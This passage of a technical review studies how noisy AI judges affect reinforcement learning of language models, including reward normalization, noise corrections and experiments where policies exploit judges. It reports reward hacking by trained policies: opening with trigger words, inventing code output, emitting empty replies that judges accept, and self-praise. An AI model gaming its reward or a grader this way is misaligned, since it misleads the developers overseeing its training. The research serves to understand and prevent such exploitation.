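The simplest remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The best-known test of this remedy on open-ended tasks is in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts with eight responses each, using a reward model that gives graded scores. The table compares training with and without the division. The first two measures are win rates judged by GPT-4o, and the last counts the distinct answers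 the model gives when asked the same thing repeatedly.

| Measure | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| NoveltyBench, distinct answers | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Dropping the division also improved most results when the researchers added a bonus for varied responses, although one creative-writing score fell slightly. It made little difference on mathematics problems with exact yes-or-no rewards. Their explanation is that tiny differences in the reward model's scores are often meaningless, and the division gives them as much weight as large ones.

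This is good evidence that inflating small differences does harm, but weaker evidence that judge noise does, because a reward model's errors are consistent. Dropping the division also changes how much each prompt counts, which might help for other reasons. The researchers trained one model per method, and the confidence intervals for the two creative-writing scores overlap slightly.

This problem is much more limited with yes-or-no rewards. In a group of eight, their standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50 unless all eight rewards are the same. Li, Jiang and colleagues point out that dividing by it therefore changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Without the division, a response rejected by chance in a group of eight good ones has an advantage of −0.875, compared with ±0.5 in an evenly split group. The rejection still weighs 1.75 times as much, down from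 2.65 times with the division, so most of the damage would remain.

Graded scores have no such limit. Li, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a title that only one of 40 people named. If the reward is the share of people who named a title, and no other list in the group contains a named title, the list with that title gets the same advantage as if all 40 people had named it. In one run with such rewards, the KL divergence from the starting model jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But a run on another model, with extra controls on list length, trained normally, so inflating small scores this way doesn't always cause trouble.

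A judge's own noise also limits how much dividing by the spread can inflate a group's scores. Scores with independent noise of 0.10 typically have a spread of at least about 0.10, even if the responses are equally good. The division still matters in the table of quality spreads above, where it multiplies the weight of the group with a spread of 0.025, relative to the group with a spread of 0.20, by about 2.2.

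Dropping the division also causes problems. Prompts whose scores naturally vary more get larger updates, and the size of every update depends on the judge's scale, so switching from a 10-point to a 100-point scale requires a new learning rate. Outliers also have more influence. In the earlier example with a mistaken zero, the seven correctly scored responses keep their full differences, but the zero gets an advantage of about −6.1, while the largest in the clean group was 1.5.

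### Scaling by the whole batch

A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of rewards across all the prompts in a training batch. This helps control the size of the update, and a group with small reward differences keeps small advantages. An unusually noisy group still affects the common divisor, but only slightly in a large batch.

Batch scaling had mixed results when Li, Jiang and colleagues compared it with group scaling in ten combinations of model and dataset, using the reward that depends on one randomly chosen person. It gave lower test scores in six cases and higher scores in four, with differences between −1.2 and +0.35 points. Their rewards were yes-or-no for each title, the case in which group scaling does the least harm, so the comparison doesn't show whether batch scaling would help with the graded scores of an AI judge.

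### GRPO and VIMPO under random flips

Giving the same noisy rewards to a different algorithm also tests whether the group comparison is the weak point. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *VIMPO* with Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. They used groups of eight and flipped each yes-or-no reward independently with 25% probability.

In GRPO, a wrong reward directly distorts the update for the whole response. VIMPO uses the reward less directly. For each token, it takes the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's. It trains the policy so that the sum of these logs over a response, multiplied by a small constant, matches the response's reward minus the group mean. It then derives each token's advantage from the same ratios, so a flipped reward changes the target for the sum but doesn't directly set the token advantages.

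| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | GRPO | VIMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards, full training | 37.4% | 39.5% |
| 25% of rewards flipped, 200 steps | 32.2% | 35.9% |

The model scored 21.1% before training, so both algorithms learned a great deal from the noisy rewards. VIMPO led GRPO by 3.7 points with flips and by 2.1 points without them. The noisy runs stopped after 200 steps and the clean ones went on longer, so the difference between the rows doesn't isolate the harm from noise. Each result also comes from a single run. Since VIMPO differs from GRPO in several ways, the experiment can't show that dividing by the standard deviation caused GRPO's larger drop in accuracy.

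Larger groups don't seem to solve the problem. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that increasing the number of responses per prompt didn't close the accuracy gap when two small Qwen2.5 models were trained with GRPO on GSM8K with added false positives and false negatives. This roughly matches the algebra, since more responses reduce the random part of each update but leave the average advantage gap between good and bad responses at $J/\sigma$, which is smaller than under a perfect judge. An accuracy gap that persists as groups grow could therefore still close with more training steps.

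### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a yes-or-no judge errs, a formula can restore the correct average rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\mathrm{FP}}{1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}} = \frac{r-\mathrm{FP}}{J}$$

With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Good responses then average 1 and bad ones average 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

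This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the mean removes the constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $1/J$. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change the divisor. They take the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the amount expected from random errors, and divide by the square root of the result.

In Dr. GRPO, the correction works without this extra step. After the mean is subtracted, the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This scales noise and signal equally, so the responses' advantages stay the same relative to one another. It does change the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty. The previous derivation showed that random errors act like a penalty coefficient of $\beta/J$, and the correction undoes this. A developer could get the same effect by multiplying $\beta$ by $J$ and dividing the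 learning rate by $J$.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested their method with random errors of known frequency. These are some of their accuracy results for Dr. GRPO, in percent. The first four rows are for GSM8K and the last two for MATH.

| Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Correct rewards | With errors | With errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
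| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

Across all of Gupta and Joshi's settings, uncorrected errors caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. These runs didn't divide by the standard deviation, so that step can't be the main reason for the losses. The training setup, which used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping, probably made them worse. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

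The correction helped in every row, but with Llama-3.2-1B it produced a better result than perfectly correct rewards, which removing noise can't explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. Alternatively, the original KL penalty may have been too strong or the learning rate too low for this model, in which case a weaker penalty or a higher rate would also have improved the run with correct rewards.

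They also tried real reward models, converting their scores to yes-or-no verdicts. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and by 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming problems. With GRPO, it added about 2.7 points on GSM8K. By their own algebra, GRPO with the corrected rewards but the usual kind of divisor should be identical to uncorrected GRPO, yet with one reward model it scored 3.7 points lower. That difference was presumably luck, and it is larger than the gain from the full correction, so the smaller gains look uncertain.

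The method needs a sample of responses whose quality is known. For GSM8K, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside about 1,500 problems with correct answers, altered the numbers in half of the answers, and counted the reward model's mistakes. By their calculation, an estimate of $J$ from a sample of this size could still be off by up to 0.11, almost a quarter of $J$'s value for one of the reward models. The altered answers may also be easier or harder to recognize than the policy's own mistakes. For medical advice or creative writing, a developer would first need people or a much better judge to supply the correct verdicts.

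A second approach needs less information. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a backward correction, which also restores the average reward, and a forward correction, which requires only the false negative rate. The forward correction changes the weight of each response in the update. A simple choice of weights shows how this can work. Give each accepted response a weight of FN and each rejected response a weight of FN − 1. With the error rates above, these are +0.1 and −0.9. A good response then averages

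$$0.9\times 0.1 - 0.1\times 0.9 = 0$$

and a bad one averages

$$0.2\times 0.1 - 0.8\times 0.9 = -0.7$$

The update makes bad responses less likely and does not directly change good ones. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the good responses become more likely. The false positive rate affects the size of the update (−0.7 is $-J$) but not its direction.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the responses that a rule-based grader rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections was enough. When the grader rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction reached an average score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real graders, the gains over the rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. The backward correction divides by $J$, so it becomes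 unstable when the judge is barely better than chance.

Both groups assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is good or bad, or at least that one average rate describes it well. That assumption fits random flips, but an AI judge may be close to random on borderline responses and consistently wrong on responses with a misleading feature. In Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong answer keys, the forward correction failed even when they supplied the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

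## Whether chance verdicts stop a model from exploiting the judge

Suppose the policy has found a trick that fools the judge on most calls but not all. Whether the occasional rejections stop the trick from spreading depends on how often the judge accepts it compared with a response that attempts the task without the trick. Random errors that affect all responses equally shrink the difference between the two acceptance rates but can't reverse it, while rejections that fall mainly on the trick can reverse it.

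### When an exploit pays

Let $x$ be the share of responses to a prompt that use the exploit. The judge accepts these with probability $a_E$ and honest responses with probability $a_H$, so the average reward is $x\,a_E + (1-x)\,a_H$. In a large group, the exploit's average advantage is then

$$\frac{(1-x)\,(a_E - a_H)}{\sigma}$$

On average, training makes the exploit more common if the judge accepts it more often than an honest response ($a_E > a_H$), and less common if the judge accepts it less often ($a_E < a_H$).

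Suppose the judge accepts the exploit 95% of the time and honest responses 70% of the time, because some honest responses are wrong and the judge misjudges others. If noise then flips each verdict with probability 10%, an acceptance rate of $a$ becomes $0.1 + 0.8a$, which gives 86% for the exploit and 66% for honest responses. The gap falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but the exploit still earns more reward on average. Flips with probability $p$ multiply the gap by $1-2p$, so the judge still accepts the exploit more often at any flip rate below 50%.

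The flips do delay exploitation. The number of samples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the smaller gap alone requires 1.6 times as many. The flips also make each verdict less predictable, which raises the factor to about 2.1. In GRPO's average update, the flips weaken the push toward exploits by 23% while exploits are rare and by half once exploits dominate.

Randomness in whether the judge catches the exploit can discourage it. If the judge catches and rejects the exploit on a random share $c$ of calls, the exploit's acceptance rate falls to $0.95(1-c)$. Once $c$ exceeds 26%, this rate is below the 70% pass rate of honest responses, and training pushes against the exploit. The required share depends heavily on the honest pass rate. The judge must catch 79% of exploits if honest responses pass only 20% of the time, but just over 5% if they pass 90% of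 the time.

A judge that consistently catches an exploit on some prompts can deter it less than one that rejects it at random at the same average rate. For example, a judge might accept the exploit 95% of the time on 70% of prompts and never on the rest. Its average acceptance rate is 66.5%, just below the 70% for honest answers, but a policy that can tell the prompts apart can keep exploiting the ones where the trick works. Chance verdicts remove that option by spreading the same rejections randomly over all prompts, although this works only if the judge rejects the exploit often enough.

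When a judge uses a pass mark, noise in the underlying score can also raise or lower the acceptance rate. Suppose a judge scores responses out of 10 and accepts anything above 6, and that both an exploit and an honest response average 6.5. Without noise, both always pass. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 for the exploit and 0.5 for the honest response, the exploit passes 63% of the time and the honest response 84%, so the noise protects training. But if the exploit averages 5.5, a noise-free judge would always reject it, while the noisy one accepts it 37% of the time. On a hard prompt where honest responses pass only 20% of the time, the noise makes the exploit earn more reward on average than an honest response.

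### Random errors and triggered errors on the same task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that the policy could learn to trigger. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a program to check the answers and adding errors to its verdicts. They trained for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four responses to each. They used DAPO, which filters out groups of responses that all receive the same reward.

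With random errors, the judge accepted a fixed share of wrong answers or rejected a fixed share of correct ones. With triggered false positives, it accepted any response that contained a certain word, or any answer close enough to the right one. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Always correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
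| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe random errors as delaying training, which eventually reaches a similar result. That fits Qwen well, but it is less certain for OLMo, which was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.

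The triggered false positives did much more damage. When the trigger was the word "Certainly", accuracy rose and then leveled off below the clean result. The policy learned to open with the word and then do mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every response contained the trigger, nearly all of them passed, so the groups no longer contained differences in reward to learn from. The same thing happened with approximate answers, where the false positive rate approached 1 by about step 50.

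Rewarding the word "python" made accuracy collapse. The policy wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output, rather than just adding the word to its usual solution. Answers produced this way were almost never right.

These patterns also appeared in three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They appeared with Dr. GRPO too, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that division can't be causing the plateaus and collapses.

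The starting error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, yet training ended worse than when both kinds were accepted, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

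Triggered false negatives were far less harmful, because the policy can learn to avoid them. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo got past the language detector by adding repetitive English words. The checker's false negative rate was near 1 at the start, so Youden's J was near 0. Rad and colleagues' equation would predict almost no learning if that rate stayed fixed.

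### Which triggers spread

To explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured how the behavior around a trigger relates to real success. They call this conditional advantage. If $n$ responses contain trigger $t$, the measure is the average

$$C_t = \frac{A^*_1 + \dots + A^*_n}{n}$$

where $A^*_k$ is the advantage that the $k$th of those responses would get from a correct checker. A positive $C_t$ means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group.

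They then tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, each in its own OLMo run. Every phrase appeared in 5 to 15% of responses before training. Four of the phrases showed the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
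| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage belong to ordinary solutions. They spread along with correct work, and training reached a plateau. "Reason step by", which had a negative conditional advantage, comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it was rarer and disappeared before it did any harm.

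That last result shows a limit of the payoff condition. The checker accepted "let me verify" every time, far more often than the average honest response, so training should have reinforced the phrase. But the checker also accepted every correct answer, so the phrase had an advantage only over wrong answers, and the policy was quickly learning to produce correct ones. An exploit that earns more reward than the average honest response can still lose out to a better way of earning the same reward, especially if the exploit starts out rare.

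### False positives that the policy didn't exploit

In three further experiments, the policy largely or completely failed to exploit a false positive. Only one of them involved chance.

In the first, the checker accepted any response whose length fell within an interval. The policy had trouble targeting the interval, and the false positive rate stayed below 0.3 in most settings. The policy more easily exploited wider intervals and an interval around 300, which is close to the length that responses reach naturally under a correct checker.

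The second used "python" as the trigger for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. The model never wrote the word during training, so it never received the false reward, and its results resembled those of clean training.

The third experiment comes closest to a judge that is fooled only some of the time. The trigger words and approximate answers earned their false reward 80% or 50% of the time instead of always. At 80%, "python" delayed training a great deal but no longer caused a complete collapse. Qwen's accuracy first fell as before, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all and learned almost as fast as with a correct checker. The milder triggers also did less damage as the probability fell.

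The payoff condition explains much of this. Under a correct checker, the policy's accuracy on this task rises from about 0.2 to about 0.9. A trigger that works half the time scores higher than the average honest response only until accuracy reaches 0.5. Its initial advantage is 0.3, compared with 0.8 for a trigger that always works. The less reliable trigger never scores higher on average than a correct answer, which always passes.

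The 80% trigger can also let the policy recover from exploiting the judge. If the trigger always works and every response contains it, all four responses in a group pass and the policy learns nothing more. At 80%, all four pass in only 41% of groups. In the other groups, a correct answer that appears by chance gets a higher reward than the exploits that failed, so training can reinforce it. This may be why Qwen recovered.

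Gupta and Joshi instead say the 50% trigger was harmless because its conditional advantage was too low. But making the trigger work half the time instead of always changed how often the exploit earned a reward, not the conditional advantage, which comes from a correct checker's verdicts.

The experiment doesn't show that randomness protects training. Lowering the probability from 100% to 50% made the verdicts less predictable, but it also halved the exploit's average reward, which alone could explain the result. A checker that always accepted "python" on half of the questions and never on the others would give the same average reward without the randomness, but nobody has compared the two.

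### Mixing in a correct checker

A developer can deliberately create a reward that catches the exploit some of the time. Egashira and colleagues did so by alternating between the faulty checker and the correct one.

Where the faulty checker had made training plateau, using the correct one on every tenth step was mostly enough to delay training instead. The same schedule only slightly delayed the "python" collapse, but using the correct checker on every second step prevented it. The exploit then earned its false reward on half of the steps, the same average as in the run where "python" worked half the time.

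In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger despite the alternation and learned to combine it with correct work, and the faulty checker's false positive rate still rose to 1. A response that opens with "Certainly" and then gives the correct sum passes both checkers, so dropping the word wouldn't raise the reward. Once every response contains the trigger, the faulty checker accepts everything, and the policy learns only on the steps with the correct checker.

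This remedy requires a correct checker. On open-ended tasks, a developer has at best a stronger judge, which may share some of the training judge's errors.

### Exploits found in practice

The triggers in these experiments were artificial, but policies also find weaknesses that nobody planted. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging each response against a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses were just a short phrase introducing a thought process, with no reasoning or answer after it. The judge accepted about 90% of all responses to these questions.

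The judge rejected one empty response in ten, but this inconsistency across questions was far from enough to stop the exploit. The run's small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, didn't stop it either. Zhao and colleagues used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, so the problem isn't specific to comparisons within a group.

A range of judges then graded ten empty responses, such as a colon or a generic opening phrase. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them 67% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12%. The judges ran at temperature zero, so random sampling didn't cause the false acceptances. A rate such as 67% mostly reflects differences between questions and phrases, and a second call would usually repeat the mistake.

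Exploitation can also depend on chance during training. Gupta and Joshi report that in another study, a policy exploited a yes-or-no judge in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed. It mostly settled on empty responses, within about 170 steps.

### Biases added to a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time. One judge scored the response against a rubric. A second looked for a particular feature, and the reward was

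$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the second judge found the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on general instructions and on medical questions. The four features were specific words, a warm closing, praise of the response itself, and a rigid three-part format.

The policy exploited six of the eight combinations. The table shows when exploitation began, which Wang and colleagues define as the point when the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had also become common among top-scoring responses. The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means no relation, and a ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses.

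| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of exploitation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closing | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Specific words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Specific words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| Medical | Three-part format | Never | |
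| Instructions | Warm closing | Never | |

Within each task, features that went along with good work spread sooner, which agrees with the results for three-word phrases. Wang and colleagues think the last two did not spread because they were rare in those settings, and that longer training might have changed this. With so few runs, the relation is only suggestive. The step at which a feature starts to spread also depends on the chosen thresholds, and for the three-part format it ranges from 301 to 443.

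Although the policy that learned to praise its own medical answers started doing so late, its score on a medical benchmark fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1. The policy trained without an added bias scored 47.4.

With graded scores, adding a rewarded feature raises the total reward as long as it lowers the rubric score by less than the bonus $\alpha$. If the second judge noticed the feature on only 60% of calls, at random, a bonus of 0.5 would average 0.3. Wang and colleagues tried a constant bonus of 0.3 in some settings, and exploitation still followed, though it began sooner with larger bonuses. Random misses at that rate would therefore probably delay these exploits without preventing them, although the experiment didn't include random misses.

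### Predicting the first exploit

The payoff condition says whether training favors an exploit, but a policy must also produce the exploit often enough to learn it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two factors in a measure called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow a certain pattern, and FPR is the share of those responses that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is thus the expected number of falsely rewarded responses per step.

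They tested it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using seven judges and 14 kinds of empty or manipulative response. The original policy produced these only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they first fine-tuned it on data containing a small, controlled proportion of each kind. In one run, the policy produced one pattern in 2.1% of its responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. It produced another in 0.6% of its responses, and the judge accepted that one 90% of the time. With 256 responses per step, their exposures were 3.3 and 1.4 expected accepted responses per step. The policy exploited the first pattern, although the judge accepted the second at a higher rate.

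The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only 6. The step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. By that relation, if a judge randomly rejected a fifth of the exploits it now accepts, exploitation would start about 25% later.

Even consistently rejecting one exploit delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that always rejected the pattern that had won before. The policy exploited another pattern instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Random rejections can therefore protect training only if they also apply to the other patterns the policy could exploit.

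Prompt difficulty affected exploitation as the payoff condition predicts. Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, in 12 of the 21 runs that started from a fine-tuned policy containing the patterns. It occurred in none of the 12 such runs on easy prompts. Early in training, the judges that were open to exploitation accepted 19 to 23% of all responses to hard prompts and 61 to 67% of those to easy ones. A pattern accepted 50% of the time would therefore earn more reward than the average response on hard prompts and less on easy ones. In one hard-prompt run, the pattern favored by exposure was accepted 30% of the time, barely above the starting policy's 26%, and it never spread.

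GRPO's division by the standard deviation widened the difference between the hard and easy prompts. An accepted response gets a larger advantage when acceptances are rare in its group, about 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard prompts compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones. Without this division, the advantage on the hard prompts would still be about twice that on the easy ones.

As an exploit spreads, the acceptance rate that other responses need to become more common also rises. Once the exploit makes up most of each group, the judge must accept them more often than it accepts the exploit. In six runs, a second pattern with a higher acceptance rate began to spread after the first. If a judge accepts an exploit only some of the time, the model may therefore learn that exploit first and a more reliable one later.

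Two of the judges sampled their verdicts at a temperature of 0.6, and the policy still exploited one of them in all three hard-prompt runs and the other in one of three. A judge that always chose the most likely token was also exploited in all three. Sampling didn't prevent exploitation, but these were different judges with different acceptance rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. The policy was small and learned the exploit patterns through fine-tuning, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models that find exploits on their own.

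### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies only the judge's randomness while keeping the judge and the policy the same. Rubric Dropout doesn't either, since it changes which verdicts count without changing the judge's own noise.

Changing the judge's temperature wouldn't be a clean test of randomness, because it also changes the average rewards. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a judge accepts each exploit with a probability of 60% and each honest response with a probability of 70%. Training then favors honest responses. At temperature zero, the judge always gives the likelier verdict, so it accepts both, and the exploit's average reward rises to equal that of the honest response. Randomness would appear to have protected training, when the difference came from the average rewards.

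A better test would call the judge 16 times on every response. One set of runs would use a single verdict picked at random from the 16 as the reward, and the other would use the average of all 16. Every response would have the same expected reward in both sets, but the standard deviation of the noise would be four times as large with single verdicts. The runs should leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, because it would rescale the two kinds of reward differently.

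If noise only delays exploitation, both sets of runs should end up exploiting the judge, with the single-verdict runs doing so later. If noise protects training, the single-verdict runs should show less exploitation at the same level of true quality. Comparing the two sets at the same step would confuse slow learning with protection. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a run stopped at step 400 would have shown no exploitation of self-praise.

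The test would need many runs because whether exploitation occurs in a given run depends so much on chance. If a policy exploits the averaged reward in half of its runs, as in the case Gupta and Joshi report, reliably detecting a fall to a quarter would take about 58 runs per set. Measuring when exploitation starts, as well as whether it does, would reduce that number. Lyu and colleagues' main runs took 4.8 hours each on one graphics processor, so two sets of 58 such runs would need about 560 hours, plus the extra calls to the judge.

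## Whether repeated calls, votes and panels remove the errors that matter

A developer can average the scores from several calls to one judge, take the majority of its yes-or-no verdicts, or combine the verdicts of different judges. All three reduce random error, but they don't remove errors that the verdicts share, which are the ones a policy can learn to exploit.

### Averaging repeated scores

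Averaging $k$ scores of the same response divides the variance of the judge noise by $k$ but leaves the true quality and the consistent error unchanged, as the bulleted summary example showed. Both therefore become easier to learn. Suppose quality and consistent error each have a standard deviation of 0.05 within a group, and judge noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. With one call per response, the reward has a correlation of 0.41 with quality and the same correlation with consistent error. Sixteen calls raise both correlations to 0.67, so averaging should speed up exploitation of the judge's error as much as real learning.

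Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging a judge's scores over repeated calls on RewardBench 2, where the judge scores four responses to each prompt and only one is correct. At a temperature of 1, GPT-5.4 gave the correct response the highest score on 71.7% of prompts with one call per response, and on 81.5% with the average of eight. Most of the gain came from the first three calls. Eight calls cost only five times as much as one, because the provider charges once for reading the prompt.

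Much of this gain comes from breaking ties, which the researchers counted as errors. The share of prompts with a tie fell from 20.4% with one call to 4.5% with eight. If these were ties for first place, the share of prompts on which a wrong response won outright rose from 7.9% to 14.0%. If a coin toss had settled the ties and got half of them right, accuracy would have been 81.9% with one call and 83.8% with eight. In training, tied responses get equal rewards, so averaging may help a policy less than the benchmark suggests.

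### Majority votes

A majority vote reduces noise too, but it also changes the expected reward. If a judge accepts a response with probability $a$ on each call, the average of $n$ verdicts still has an expected value of $a$. The majority of an odd number of verdicts accepts the response with probability

$$M_n(a) = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, a^j (1-a)^{n-j}$$

| One call | Three votes | Nine votes | Twenty-five votes |
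|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 85% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 0.04% |

Majority voting works very well if the judge is equally likely to err on every response of the same quality. With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1, nine votes raise Youden's J from 0.70 to 0.98. But if the judge accepts a particular bad response 60% of the time, that response wins a majority of nine votes 73% of the time and a majority of twenty-five votes 85% of the time.

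Majority voting can make training favor an exploit that it would otherwise make rarer. Suppose a judge accepts correct responses 90% of the time and ordinary wrong ones 10% of the time. On a prompt where 70% of honest responses are correct, it accepts 66% of honest responses. If it accepts an exploit 60% of the time, the exploit earns less on average than an honest response, so training makes the exploit rarer. With a majority vote of nine, the acceptance rates become 70% for honest responses and 73% for the exploit, so training favors the exploit.

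Voting can also help. On a harder prompt where only 30% of honest responses are correct, the same judge accepts 34% of honest responses on single calls. An exploit that it accepts 40% of the time therefore earns more than honest responses do. With a majority vote over nine calls, the exploit earns less than honest responses, because its acceptance rate falls to 27% while theirs falls only to 30%. Using the average of the nine verdicts as the reward would give the same expected rewards as a single call.

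Voting can correct only the verdicts that go against the judge's own majority, and their share can't exceed the judge's flip rate, which is the share of paired calls that disagree. Sun and colleagues found that judges of computer-using agents changed 6 to 9% of their verdicts on a second run, so voting could correct at most about that many. The weakest of their 27 judges was wrong on 31% of cases, and voting would leave most of those errors in place unless that judge is far less consistent than the ones they reran.

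A majority vote among the policy's own answers is a different kind of reward because it uses no judge. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, this reward improved Qwen2.5-3B on science questions at first, but performance collapsed after 500 steps as the policy converged on a single output because that maximized agreement.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Different judges may make different consistent errors, in which case a panel can reduce errors that repeated calls cannot. The benefit depends on the correlation $r$ between the judges' errors. If each of $n$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average error is

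$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\,\bigl[\,n + n(n-1)\,r\,\bigr] = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{n}$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore worth this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

Nine judges are equivalent to two independent votes if the correlation between their errors, $r$, is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only $1/r$, or about 2.3, independent votes.

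The formula also applies to repeated calls to one judge, whose errors correlate because every call includes the judge's consistent error. If consistent error and noise have equal variance, $r$ is 0.5 and nine calls are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes. A panel of equally accurate judges does better than repeated calls only if different judges' errors correlate less than one judge's errors do across calls.

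*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven families on four tests. In three of them, the models judged how short statements relate to each other, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, they judged which of two responses is better. The last column shows Kohli's estimate of how well the same nine judges would do if their errors were independent.

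| Test | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
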